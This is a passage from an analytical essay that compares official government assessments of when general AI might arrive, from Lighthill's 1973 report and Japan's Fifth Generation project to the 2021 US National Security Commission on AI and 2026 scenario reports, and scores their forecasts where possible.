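The Government Office for Science's *Artificial intelligence* (2016) gives the views of the government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, and grew out of a seminar on law and ethics in February 2016. It contains no judgment about general AI. According to an annex, the paper was meant to look three to five years ahead, so 2036 was outside its scope.

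The paper describes AI as "not a replacement, or substitute for human intelligence," a line Hall and Pesenti reprinted. The line describes the AI of 2016 and should not count as a forecast that machines will never do what people do, though it sounds like one out of context. The original goes on to say that AI reaches conclusions in an entirely different way from humans and can "complement or exceed our own abilities." Walport's example was Lee Se-dol, who had won every game of Go since losing to AlphaGo, partly by using strategies like the program's.

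Two other passages are closer to forecasts. One is the statement, in a discussion of government decisions, that there "will always be a 'human in the loop'." A single counterexample could refute this, but it can never be confirmed. People would also struggle to agree on a counterexample because, as Walport's paper points out, a person who never questions the machine's advice provides no oversight.

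The other passage is about jobs. The Government Office for Science found little agreement on how many would be lost. Deloitte expected automation to affect 35 percent of UK jobs within 10 to 20 years, while the OECD put only 10 percent at risk. The Office warned that automation threatened routine office work as well as routine manual work, and that a degree would not necessarily protect workers, though it still expected demand for highly skilled workers to keep rising. American job losses are now concentrated in offices, so the warning has aged better than the White House's prediction from the same year that low-paid workers would suffer most, although a British forecast should be tested on British jobs.

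The House of Lords report *AI in the UK* (2018) covered much of what Hall and Pesenti had left out, with sections on education, inequality, and social and political cohesion. Its chapter on mitigating the risks of AI has sections on legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons, but none on general AI. These headings suggest that the Lords were mainly concerned with harms from systems that already existed or soon might, though they don't show how far off the Lords thought general AI was.

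The University of Birmingham (2021) traced the origins of the UK government's ten-year *National AI Strategy* (2021) to the Hall–Pesenti review. In the strategy, ministers wrote that the government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the unforeseeable changes it would bring. "Non-aligned" means pursuing goals that differ from what people intend. Ministers also promised to treat both narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue, and to monitor progress in AI more precisely and promptly.

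This was a real change from 2017, but it can't be scored as a timeline judgment, because "long term" has no date attached and a government can take a risk seriously whether it thinks the chance is 1 percent or 50. The promise of better monitoring may be the most revealing part, since it implies that ministers did not think they were following the technology closely enough to say more. The strategy also predicted that AI would have a "profound" effect on businesses over the next ten years. That period ends in September 2031, but the strategy gave no measure of what would count as profound.

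### Whether silence is a judgment

The Hall–Pesenti review does not discuss general AI, so it gives no explicit forecast of when it might arrive. The omission could suggest that Hall and Pesenti thought it was far away. They knew the White House had discussed it, and they were advising ministers on how to prepare for AI, so they would probably have mentioned it if they had thought it might arrive within 15 or 20 years.

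The £630 billion estimate supports this reading. It runs to 2035, almost as far as the White House's forecast. A machine that could match people at every cognitive task could do a large share of the country's paid work, so an economist who expected one before 2035 would presumably have predicted a much bigger gain, or an upheaval that no single figure could describe. By repeating the estimate, Hall and Pesenti seem to have accepted a future in which AI remained a useful tool. The recommendations on skills are weaker evidence, because a master's course brings benefits within a few years, and even someone who expected general AI by 2035 would have had reason to fund one.

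However, the review's silence on general AI is consistent with many opinions. Hall and Pesenti might have put the chance at 1 percent or 30 percent, or thought that nobody could know, which is roughly what Hall's article implies. They might also have disagreed with each other. Using a consultant's headline figure did not commit them to all of the consultant's assumptions. Their brief also did not ask about general AI, so leaving it out does not show that they thought it unlikely.

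Any score for the review's silence on general AI would be arbitrary, because the scorer would have to choose the forecast as well as grade it. If the scorer treats the silence as agreement with the White House, Hall and Pesenti get the White House's score, which will be excellent if general AI does not arrive by October 2036 and very poor if it does. If the scorer treats it as having no idea, they get the score for a 50% forecast whatever happens.

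Leaving the review unscored has a drawback, though, because comparing governments only on their forecasts would reward those that avoided making any. The White House gave a date, so it is the only one that could be proved wrong.

It is fairest not to score Hall and Pesenti for accuracy, and to ask separately whether anyone in government was considering general AI over the next 20 years. In 2016 and 2017 the chief scientific adviser was looking three to five years ahead, and ministers had asked Hall and Pesenti about industry. Both assignments were reasonable, but neither called for a view on general AI over 20 years. The government that set the questions is therefore more responsible for the omission than Hall and Pesenti are.

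## The 2021 report of the US National Security Commission on AI

Congress asked the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) how the United States should advance AI and related technologies to meet its security and defense needs, a broader question than British ministers had given Hall and Pesenti. The law that set up the commission defined AI in five ways, one of which covers systems "designed to think or act like a human." The commission could therefore consider general AI, though Congress did not ask when it would be achieved.

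Members of Congress appointed 12 of the 15 commissioners, the secretary of defense two and the secretary of commerce one, according to HSToday, a news site on homeland security. Schmidt, the chair, used to run Google, and Work, the vice chair, had been deputy secretary of defense. Safra Catz ran Oracle, and Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud computing business. Andrew Moore worked at Google, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft and Steve Chien at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Jason Matheny directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Several commissioners worked at companies that were building advanced AI, so they were at least as well placed as the White House officials of 2016 to predict how it would develop.

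Some of those companies also stood to gain if the government bought more AI. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* says that Moore and Horvitz abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest. These interests are a reason to discount the commission's enthusiasm for adopting AI, but less of a reason to distrust a long timeline for general AI, since a company selling AI would usually gain more from a short one.

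### "Decades away"

The passage "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence" takes up less than a page of NSCAI's *Draft Final Report*, released in January 2021. The commission contrasted AI, which had so far shown deep but narrow skills, with people, who learn without labeled examples, carry skills from one task to another and reason with a large store of common sense. It noted a debate over whether general AI would need specific breakthroughs or come from a gradual widening of skills, but thought the field needed significant progress in several research areas either way. It wrote that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed," but that the United States should work toward general AI anyway.

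The commission did not explain what the breakthroughs would achieve. If it meant general AI in the White House's sense, the draft rules that out until at least January 2041, more than four years after the White House's forecast window ends.

If the commission meant any breakthrough toward "more general" AI, the phrase in its heading, its judgment has already proved wrong. Less than two years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could draft a letter, explain a poem and correct a computer program. The first reading is more favorable to the commission and probably closer to what it meant, since the same sentence also mentions "long-term goals" and "more human-like capabilities."

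Taken literally, "decades away" gives general AI no chance of arriving before 2041, so the forecast's Brier score would be either 0 or 1. As a check, the simple model of past failures that gave 11 to 25 percent for the White House forecast gives 11 to 23 percent for the 20 years from 2021. The range is slightly lower because the field had by then failed for 65 years instead of 60. The model ignores everything researchers had learned in the meantime.

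The commission gave no source for "decades away." The nearest footnote supports a different statement, that some groups were trying to build more general AI. It cites two lists from popular technology sites, one of the "Top 4 AI companies" in the race to general AI and one of "9 Companies Doing Exceptional Work In AGI, Just Like OpenAI." The lists are enough to show that such companies existed. But the commission cited research papers on most of the chapter's other technical topics, and it had members from Google and Microsoft. The footnote therefore suggests that it gave general AI less attention than those topics.

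The phrase should be credited to the January draft and not, without further evidence, to the text that the commissioners approved in March. In the web edition of the final report, NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the passage opens with the same sentence as in the draft. But the commission revised what it wrote about general AI. In the final report it warned that advances might bring sudden leaps in capability and new risks, and it called for work to keep AI systems aligned with people's goals and values, neither of which appears in the draft's passage.

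The notes in the web edition do not include the two lists of companies. They also lack the draft's references on commonsense reasoning and on teams of people and machines, so the absence of the lists is not good evidence that the commission dropped them.

### GPT-3 and the limits of foresight

Two pages before the passage on general AI, the commission wrote that forecasting AI was difficult, and that five years earlier "few would have predicted" systems able to write text almost indistinguishable from a person's. This was a good reason to avoid unqualified predictions, and the commission kept the admission in its final report. The commission's source for the example was *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper in which OpenAI researchers introduced the language model GPT-3.

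OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, without anyone labeling the right answers by hand. Users could then give the model a new task by describing the task or giving a few examples. The same model could translate a sentence, answer a question or do simple arithmetic, though not always well. This is a form of transfer learning, in which a model uses what it learned on one task to learn or perform another.

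GPT-3 therefore already had weak versions of two of the three abilities that the commission used to distinguish people from machines. It learned without labeled examples and applied what it learned to other tasks. In a footnote in both versions of the report, the commission described current machine learning systems as trained for narrow tasks, unable to generalize to related problems and dependent on large amounts of labeled data. GPT-3 was at least a partial exception to all three limitations.

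The commission had seen evidence of this. In a table of current uses, it said the newest language systems could answer questions, write from context and produce computer code from spoken or written descriptions. It also cited a news story about a developer who used GPT-3 to make an app that builds websites from a description. But it put all of this under "Natural Language Understanding," one application among several, and did not connect it to general AI.

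GPT-3 was unreliable. Its developers reported that it had special difficulty with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in a refrigerator. A careful reader in January 2021 could have concluded that larger models of the same kind would soon stop improving, so the commission is not to blame for failing to foresee the boom, but it was too sure of its judgment. It admitted that almost everyone had missed one of the biggest developments of the previous five years, yet wrote as if it could rule out a bigger one for the next 20 years.

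In September 2020 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI sent the commission their *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), which recommended acknowledging the limits of foresight and building institutions that could adapt. The commission did acknowledge those limits, but elsewhere in the draft it said the AI revolution "is not a strategic surprise," because Americans could anticipate how research would turn into applications. That claim is hard to reconcile with what the commission wrote about language models.

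People close to the commission later changed their minds about general AI. In October 2021 Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit, to continue the commission's work. In *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways*, Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024) expected general AI to arrive in leaps, including some within 12 to 18 months. They wrote that many on SCSP's team had followed the subject since their early days at the commission, where Ylli Bajraktari had been executive director. SCSP's *AGI Memo* (January 2025) put "the next level of AGI" within the year. One of its two sources for this was an essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the other was by Bajraktari, so the short timeline was not much better supported than the long one.

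A change this large is some evidence that the earlier view was too confident. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives an event a 5 percent chance, there should be at most a one-in-ten chance that the forecaster later raises it to 50 percent. About half of the events that reach 50 percent happen, so if more than one in ten reached it, more than 5 percent would happen, and the original figure would have been too low. If the draft was well calibrated, a move from "decades away" to "this year" within four years should have been rare.

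This argument has limits, because rare things do happen and the new organization's staff were not the 15 commissioners. The staff may also have overcorrected. "The next level of AGI" refers to a graded scale, and the next level could fall well short of a machine that matches people at every cognitive task.

### The commission's other expectations

The draft contains four other expectations about AI that can be compared with later events. The commission repeated all four in the final report but changed the wording on China.

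| Expectation | Period | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid methods would help define AI research | 2021 to 2031 | Behind so far, because scaling drove much of the progress |
| AI lacked commonsense reasoning | 2021 | Accurate when written |
| No slowdown was in sight | Not stated | Correct |
| China could overtake the United States in AI | 2021 to 2031 | Has not happened, but the period is still open |

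Hybrid methods combine different approaches to AI, for example by joining a neural network to handwritten rules or to known laws of physics. One of the commission's examples was a system that predicts lake temperatures from both data and physics. The commission also expected new ways of learning to reduce the need for vast data sets.

Much of the progress came instead from better algorithms and from scaling, which means training larger models with more data and computing power. Together, these improved language models substantially, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Developers came to use more data, although the commission had expected them to need less. METR also notes that some people think general AI will require fundamentally new approaches, so hybrid methods may still become more important before 2031.

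CSET's *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, from the center Matheny used to direct, gives the commission some support. It describes how developers often make progress by combining a model with other components or techniques, and then build the resulting ability into a single model. For example, users found that language models did better when asked to write out their reasoning step by step, and OpenAI later trained its o1 model to reason this way. If any combination of parts counts as a hybrid, the commission was partly right. But the commission's own examples paired neural networks with rules or physics, while in CSET's examples a single model often ends up doing the whole job.

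The commission wrote that these efforts would "likely" define the decade. On the intelligence agencies' scale, the midpoint of "likely" gives a Brier score of about 0.11 if the forecast comes true and 0.46 if it does not. Current evidence suggests that the forecast will prove wrong about hybrid methods. But the commission also named human-machine teaming, better training methods and explainable AI, and some part of a list that long was almost certain to be right, so the score for the whole forecast would depend on who did the scoring.

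The statement about commonsense reasoning described AI as it was in 2021 and was not a forecast. It was accurate, as GPT-3's trouble with the cheese illustrates. But the commission did predict that machines would close the gap through advances in categorization, language understanding and "generalized structured ontologies," which are organized catalogs of concepts and the relations between them. It cited Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common sense by hand. The prediction was only partly right, because language models have since made far more difference than the catalogs.

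The report's expectation that AI progress would not slow down has held up best. Nearly six years later, AI is still improving quickly. The reasoning was weaker, however. The commission cited rising investment in AI companies, which was relevant, but also record global research and development spending of $1.7 trillion, which covers research of every kind. Given the rising investment and its own expectation of no slowdown, the commission should have been less sure that general AI was decades away.

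The forecast about China is the hardest to score. In the draft, the commission wrote that China "could surpass the United States as the world's AI superpower" within the next decade. In the final report, quoted in ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats*, it added the condition "if current trends do not change." Like the £630 billion estimate, the forecast has no probability attached, and the condition makes it almost impossible to refute. If the United States still leads in 2031, the commission's members can say that the trends changed. They might be right, because such a warning is meant to prevent what it predicts.

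According to FedScoop, Schmidt and other leaders of the commission made a bolder estimate outside the report, that China was only a few years from surpassing the United States in technical capabilities. That estimate was too short. In January 2025, SCSP judged that the United States led "for now" in the performance of the most advanced models, though it thought China was better organized in its ambitions, adoption and infrastructure. In December 2026, American companies still have the strongest public models, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. The gap is small enough that the ten-year forecast could still come true.

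### Ready by 2025

The Pentagon appears to have only partly met the goal Schmidt and Work set for it of being "AI-ready" by 2025. It opened a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that the department had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce. Without doing so, the department cannot easily show that it has enough AI specialists. The commission also set no threshold for the digital literacy it wanted, so the Pentagon and its critics could reasonably disagree about whether the department had achieved it.

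### Whether the urgency makes up for the timeline

A defender of the commission could reply that its advice hardly depended on when general AI would arrive. The commission wanted the government to act quickly because of AI that already existed or soon would. In the draft, it argued that many of the most important effects would come from using existing algorithms, some more than a decade old. In its *Final Report Executive Summary*, it acknowledged that much about AI remained to be discovered but held that it knew enough to begin. Schmidt and Work made a similar point, borrowing a dilemma from former secretary of state Henry Kissinger that leaders have to make big decisions while they still know little.

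This is a good defense of much of the report. Training officials, testing AI systems before using them and securing the supply of computer chips would have been worthwhile whether general AI was 10 years away or 50. The commission expected a long wait for general AI but still wanted the country to keep working toward it, so following its advice would have meant acting before 2041.

It is a weaker defense of what the commission left out. None of the draft's 16 chapters is about general AI. If the commissioners had thought it might arrive within 10 or 20 years, they would probably have asked how to protect such a system from theft, how to test something that could do most kinds of work, and who should control it. A shorter timeline can change the advice a great deal. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which also advises Congress, made a program modeled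 on the Manhattan Project to acquire general AI its top recommendation (The Washington Times, 2024). Even if that was bad advice, a commission would be unlikely to give it about a technology it thought was decades away.

Whether the commission's urgency was wise also depends on how soon general AI arrives. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* criticized the commission for reinforcing a belief, already common among senior policymakers, that the United States was in a protracted struggle with China for global supremacy. If general AI is far off, the main drawbacks of such a race are its expense and the ordinary dangers of military competition. If it is close, a race could also push both countries to build very capable systems before anyone knows how to control them. The commission did propose talks with China and Russia to keep military AI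 from escalating a conflict, and the final report's call for work on alignment addresses part of the problem. But a commission that expected general AI within 20 years would have had to weigh the dangers of racing toward it against those of falling behind.

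## Other official assessments since 1973

The White House, Hall and Pesenti, and the National Security Commission on AI all published reports between 2016 and 2021. Two of them discussed the timing of general AI, and both thought it was decades away. Three reports from a five-year period cannot show whether governments are usually that cautious, or whether such caution is usually right. Older documents help with the second question because their forecast periods have ended.

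### Britain, 1973

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI funding. According to John McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, the council's head, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill for a report to help the council decide on them. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid flow. He had no background in AI, and spent two months reading and talking to researchers before finishing *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (Lighthill, 1973) in July 1972.

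Lighthill found respectable progress in programs built for particular jobs, such as working out the structure of a chemical, and in computer models of the nervous system. He found very little in "building robots", his term for making machines that imitate broad human abilities such as common-sense problem solving. To him, the field's great goal, a general-purpose program, seemed "as remote as ever."

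Lighthill also wrote that people who had studied the work generally thought it unrealistic to expect highly general systems that could learn and handle a large store of knowledge in the 20th century. But respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a person was possible in the 1980s, and had also written of machines exceeding human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill sided with the skeptics, who were right. If "unrealistic" meant a chance of 5 to 20 percent, their Brier score is between 0.003 and 0.04, while anyone who gave even odds to machines exceeding human intelligence by 2000 scores 0.25.

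Lighthill's main argument was about the "combinatorial explosion." When a program has to work out how facts fit together, the number of possible combinations grows far faster than the number of facts. Ten items can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and 20 items in more than two billion billion. Faster computers would therefore help much less than people hoped. He argued that the successful programs worked because people had supplied knowledge that narrowed the search. The best chess programs of the time played like a good English club player, and most of their skill came from a human-written formula for judging positions.

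Lighthill openly addressed the best evidence against his view, a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that could hold a conversation about colored blocks on an imaginary table. The program had made some researchers optimistic again. Lighthill admired the work but pointed out that a large computer and very sophisticated programming were barely enough for a slow conversation about a few blocks, so he did not expect the method to work for broader subjects.

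In January 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, like Lighthill, had just seen a surprisingly good language program, in its case GPT-3, which was less than a year old. Neither reviewer changed the long-term outlook because of one program. Lighthill's decision held up for decades, while the commission's looked doubtful within two years, so leaving an outlook unchanged after one impressive system is not in itself a sign of good or bad judgment. Lighthill did explain why the program he had seen would be hard to extend, which the commission did not do for GPT-3.

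He predicted that over the next 25 years, up to 1997, AI would break up and no longer be thought of as one field. Each kind of application would move closer to the industry or science that used it, and "building robots" would lose prestige and then money.

This was about half right. In the 1980s many companies adopted expert systems, programs made of if-then rules that engineers had collected by interviewing specialists, which fits Lighthill's view that success came from detailed knowledge of one subject. *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, describes AI research as rather "stove-piped", with experts in computer vision often knowing little about language. But universities went on treating AI as a single branch of computer science, and after 2010 one method, deep learning,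 took over much of the field. The prediction about money is a poor test of foresight because Lighthill was writing for a funder, which could make the prediction come true if it believed him.

Lighthill was less reliable on particular abilities. The table compares his remarks with later events, using accounts from JASON, the 2016 White House report and *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, a review written in about 1984 by the computer scientist Brian Gaines.

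| Ability | Lighthill's view in 1972 | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Reading handwriting | "Completely out of reach" | Researchers trained a neural network on handwritten zip codes by 1989 |
| Recognizing speech | Learning feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits | US projects met a 1,000-word target, on restricted subjects, by 1976 |
| Chess | Masters beat the best programs easily | IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in May 1997 |
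| Translation | Poor prospects for a commercially valuable program | Usable only in the several years before 2016 |

Most of these remarks describe the state of the art and are not forecasts, so counting them all as errors would be unfair. Lighthill's remark on translation held for his whole 25-year period. He had recommended chess as a way to decide between the skeptics and the enthusiasts, and Deep Blue won within two months of the end of that period. It combined modest chess knowledge with an enormous amount of fast search, so Lighthill was right that the machine's own contribution was speed, but he underestimated what speed could achieve. Anyone who used chess to settle the argument in 1997 would have sided with the enthusiasts and been wrong about general AI for at least two more decades.

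### Japan, 1982

Japan's government, by contrast, was too optimistic. In 1981 it announced a program to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason with stored knowledge and communicate with people through speech, writing and pictures. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry funded the program, which began in April 1982 and was planned to last about ten years. Tohru Moto-oka of Tokyo University, who chaired the main committee, wrote that the intelligence of these systems would be "greatly improved to match that of a human being."

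On its own, that sentence reads like a forecast of general AI by the early 1990s. The technical plan was more modest. As Gaines summarizes it, the planners wanted:

- a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 percent accuracy, which would leave the rest to human translators and cost at most 30 percent as much as they did
- a typewriter that took dictation with a vocabulary of 10,000 words
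- a question-answering system with 5,000 words and 10,000 rules of inference
- a program that played Go at the first amateur grade
- a machine that performed between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second, when the project's first machine was to manage 30,000.

A computer that met all these targets would still have been far from able to do everything a person can do. The targets are also much easier to check than Moto-oka's sentence, which includes no test for matching a human being.

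Japan's reasons for the plan were partly commercial. Gaines argued that chip makers were heading for a surplus that only ordinary consumers could absorb, and that consumers would buy computers only if they could use them without training. That explains why Japan wanted such machines but is not evidence that anyone could build them. Prestige was another motive, and a modest plan would not have served it. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who reviewed the project as it ended, recalled that it was also meant to raise Japan's standing and answer the charge that the country only exploited knowledge from abroad.

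Still, officials were not alone in their optimism. Gaines reviewed each target and judged those for translation, speech and question answering not very demanding. He had some evidence. IBM had reported recognizing between 67 and 99 percent of one speaker's words with a 1,000-word vocabulary, and the largest expert system he mentioned already had about 2,500 rules.

The project disappointed almost everyone. Watkins, in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reprints a June 1992 *New York Times* article reporting that Japan had spent $400 million and missed many of its goals, and that the government was giving the software away to anyone who wanted it. The *Los Angeles Times* (1989) quoted an observer who noted that the machine had 64 parallel processors, although the planners had first spoken of 1,000. The project almost certainly missed its Go target too, since a 1997 newspaper article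 that JASON quotes still described a decent game of Go as beyond computers.

In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) praised the project for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for its gains from parallel processing. These achievements did not make computers much better at translation or Go.

The Fifth Generation was a program with goals, so by the test used for the Pentagon's 2025 date, it failed mainly in execution. But a government does not usually commit ten years of funding to targets it thinks are out of reach, so the plan implied a forecast, even if nobody wrote one down. That forecast was roughly 20 years too early for translation and at least five years too early for Go.

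The Japanese project also chose the wrong method, relying on logic, with knowledge written as explicit rules. According to JASON, the basic parts of deep learning were all in place by the 1980s, but researchers lacked the labeled data and computing power to make them work until after 2010. Lighthill and the Japanese planners disagreed completely about how fast AI would advance, but neither expected that learning would eventually produce most of the progress. Lighthill had dismissed it as a route to general systems.

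### The US Defense Department, 2017

JASON's report appeared in January 2017, three months after the White House's. An assistant secretary of defense had asked the group to explain recent advances in AI and how they might relate to general AI. JASON defined general AI much as the White House did, but added the ability to sustain long-term goals.

JASON judged that AI was in the middle of a revolution but that there were "no present signs" of a corresponding one in general AI. It advised the department to keep its spending on general AI modest. Asked by the department whether researchers had made the breakthroughs needed for machines to acquire knowledge in a general way, JASON answered, "Generally speaking, no." It gave no date for general AI. It came closest by quoting a panel of prominent researchers, convened by Stanford University and looking ahead to 2030, who thought machines with lasting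 goals of their own were unlikely in the near future.

This describes 2016 and early 2017 well. JASON's best argument was that people had twice mistaken a narrow success for a general one. Many had believed that a computer would need something like human thought to win at chess, and later at Go. Deep Blue and AlphaGo won without it, and JASON saw neither win as a breakthrough in general cognition.

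The report was weakest in where it looked for signs of general AI. JASON treated general AI as a small research area with few people and little money, and concluded that the methods behind the boom "may impact AGI only modestly." This is the closest the report comes to a forecast, and it looks wrong. The systems that have come closest to general AI are deep neural networks built by the mainstream of the field, so someone who watched only the people who called their work general AI would have missed most of the important work.

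JASON came close to seeing this in observations that were better than its conclusion but didn't change it. It noted that no machine could look at a photograph of a street musician playing the accordion and discuss whether a passerby would put money in the musician's bag. But it wrote that there was no clear line between what computer vision could already do and what might require general intelligence, and that deep learning might one day handle the question if somebody assembled enough data about human behavior. Today's general-purpose models can discuss a photograph like that. As JASON also expected, AI's successes have kept shifting the boundary between AI and general AI.

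JASON was too optimistic about self-driving cars, a much narrower subject. It thought that policy was by then holding them back more than technology was. A later chapter was more accurate. It said that the cars were only just becoming acceptable in easy conditions and that military vehicles would need at least another decade of hard work. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but they still make mistakes in unusual conditions, as the California freeway ban of November 2026 shows.

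### The European Parliament, 2016 to 2017

The drafts of the European Parliament's resolution on robotics survive, and they show how a timeline judgment can disappear. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, was responsible for the text. In her first version, the draft report of May 2016 (Delvaux, *recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*), she wrote that AI could possibly surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades." She warned that if humanity did not prepare, this could threaten its ability to control AI and perhaps to survive.

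The wording then changed in two steps:

| Version | When AI might surpass human intellect | Warning about control and survival |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, May 2016 | "within the space of a few decades" | Yes |
| Delvaux's own amendment | "in a long-term perspective" | Yes |
| Committee report, January 2017 | "in the long-term" | No |
| Final resolution, February 2017 | "in the long-term" | No |

The list of amendments in Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)* shows that Delvaux removed the date herself. The committee's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017) no longer included the warning, and the full Parliament kept the committee's wording of the sentence.

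The committee seems to have been removing both alarming and hopeful speculation. Along with the alarming forecast, it cut a claim that robotics and AI had the potential for "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term. The final version of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) dropped the forecast's date but kept much of the concern. It called for research into possible long-term risks and said it was essential for humans to control intelligent machines at all times.

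Only the draft's date could have been checked. If "a few" means three, that date would be about 2046, whereas nobody can ever show that something will not happen "in the long-term." Neither version gives a probability for the event, so neither can have a Brier score.

Another of Delvaux's amendments proposed a shorter period for the law itself. It asked for legislation on developments foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, and for an update if robots became more autonomous than anyone could reasonably predict. This was a sensible way to handle an uncertain timeline, because members did not have to agree on a date.

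Delvaux and the White House disagreed less in 2016 than their wording suggests. Delvaux thought machines might surpass people within a few decades, while the White House thought they would not match people for at least decades. Someone who expected general AI in about 2045 could have agreed with both. They differed more on policy, since Delvaux saw the timeline as a reason to prepare and the White House argued that distant worries should not drive current policy.

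### Official wording since 2023

After ChatGPT, official bodies mostly stopped saying that general AI was far away. They began to publish sets of possible futures.

The Government Office for Science prepared *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) for the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023. The office described five scenarios for 2030, ranging from one in which AI disappoints to others in which very capable systems are hard to control, but did not say how likely each one was. Seven years earlier, it had looked only three to five years ahead.

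The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made bolder forecasts in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). It judged it almost certain that existential risks from AI would not materialize within three years, and highly likely that they would not within ten. Those periods end in February 2027 and February 2034. A catastrophe that proved the forecasts badly wrong might leave nobody to score them. They are also not forecasts about general AI, since a machine could match people at every cognitive task without causing a catastrophe.

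Two international reports from 2026 again used scenarios. The second *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 countries, said that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its present pace or speed up dramatically. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* described four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

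In 2030 it should be possible to say which scenario came closest, so these documents can be resolved in a loose sense. They cannot be scored, because a list that covers every outcome cannot turn out to be wrong. Suppose a reader of the OECD paper gives each of its four scenarios a 25 percent chance. On Brier's original scale, which adds up the squared errors for all the outcomes, the score is

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

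whichever scenario comes true. The reader has learned what to prepare for but has not learned what to expect. Rough probabilities for each scenario would fix this, and they would commit the OECD to very little.

The most urgent official statement came from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on November 30, 2026. In a speech on keeping humans in control of AI, published by the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham warned that AI could be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. "Could" and "near" are as hard to score as the European Parliament's "long-term", although they suggest the change may come soon. Burnham was also trying to persuade other countries to sign an agreement, so the warning is best read partly as advocacy, like the commission's demand that the Pentagon be ready by 2025. Even so, it differs greatly from the White House's view ten years earlier.

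### The judgments side by side

| Assessment | Judgment | Window | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthill, 1973 | No highly general learning system this century | To 2000 | Right |
| Lighthill, 1973 | AI will break up as a field | To 1997 | Partly right |
| Fifth Generation, 1982 | Targets for translation, speech, Go and others | To about 1992 | Many missed |
| Delvaux's draft, 2016 | AI may surpass human intellect in a few decades | To about 2046 | Open, no probability |
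| JASON, 2017 | Deep learning may affect general AI only modestly | None | Looks wrong |
| European Parliament, 2017 | AI may surpass human intellect in the long term | None | Cannot be scored |
| Government Office for Science, 2023 | Five scenarios | To 2030 | Open, no probabilities |
| House of Lords, 2024 | Existential risks very unlikely to materialize | To 2027 and 2034 | Open, on course |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Slower, steady or faster progress all plausible | To 2030 | Cannot be scored |
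| OECD, 2026 | Four scenarios | To 2030 | Open, no probabilities |
| Burnham, 2026 | Self-improving AI could be near | None | Cannot be scored |

Among the official bodies in the table, only the White House and the Lords combined a probability word with a fixed number of years, and the Lords were forecasting something else. The White House's skepticism, however, was typical of its time, since JASON reached much the same view within months.

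### How the choice of reports could mislead

Only the forecasts from 1973 and 1982 cover periods that have fully ended. These two cases are a poor guide to how often governments are right, because both are famous partly for how things turned out. People remember the Fifth Generation because it failed so publicly. A Japanese plan that met dull targets with little publicity would probably not be in the table. People remember Lighthill's report for the damage that many AI researchers believe it did to their field in Britain.

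The sample also favors documents that contain a judgment. Hall and Pesenti made no forecast about general AI, and there must be many other national strategies like theirs. Leaving them out makes governments look more willing to commit to a judgment than they are. All but one of the cases come from Europe, the United States or international bodies, and the table doesn't show what Chinese officials expected.

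Several of the judgments are not independent of each other. The White House, JASON and Delvaux all wrote in 2016, after the same advances and with access to many of the same experts. If those experts were mistaken, all the officials who listened to them would be mistaken too, and counting their reports separately would make one shared error look like several independent ones.

Forecasts that general AI will not arrive soon can build a perfect record without any evidence behind them. Suppose an office has announced every year since 1973, without ever looking at evidence, that there will be no general AI in the next 20 years, and general AI then arrives in 2030. The announcements from 1973 to 2009 would all be right, and the 20 from 2010 to 2029 would all be wrong. Yet in 2026 the office could point to 34 completed forecasts without an error. Lighthill did give arguments, but his success should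 be discounted because a skeptic with no arguments would have earned the same score.

A fairer test would choose the reports before reading them. It could cover every assessment of AI that the G7 governments commissioned between 2010 and 2020, including those that do not mention general AI, and record what each one said about timing. This would show how often officials make such judgments, but it would add few forecasts that can be scored yet, because most of the forecast periods have not ended.

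## Whether general AI has arrived: the 2016 milestones checked in December 2026

The White House's 20-year forecast has almost ten years left to run, but the 2016 report also includes milestones that anyone can check today. At workshops that year, researchers suggested how the government might recognize that general AI was getting close. The National Science and Technology Council sorted their suggestions into three types and reported them without choosing among them or attaching dates.

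| Sign that general AI may be approaching | Example in the 2016 report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
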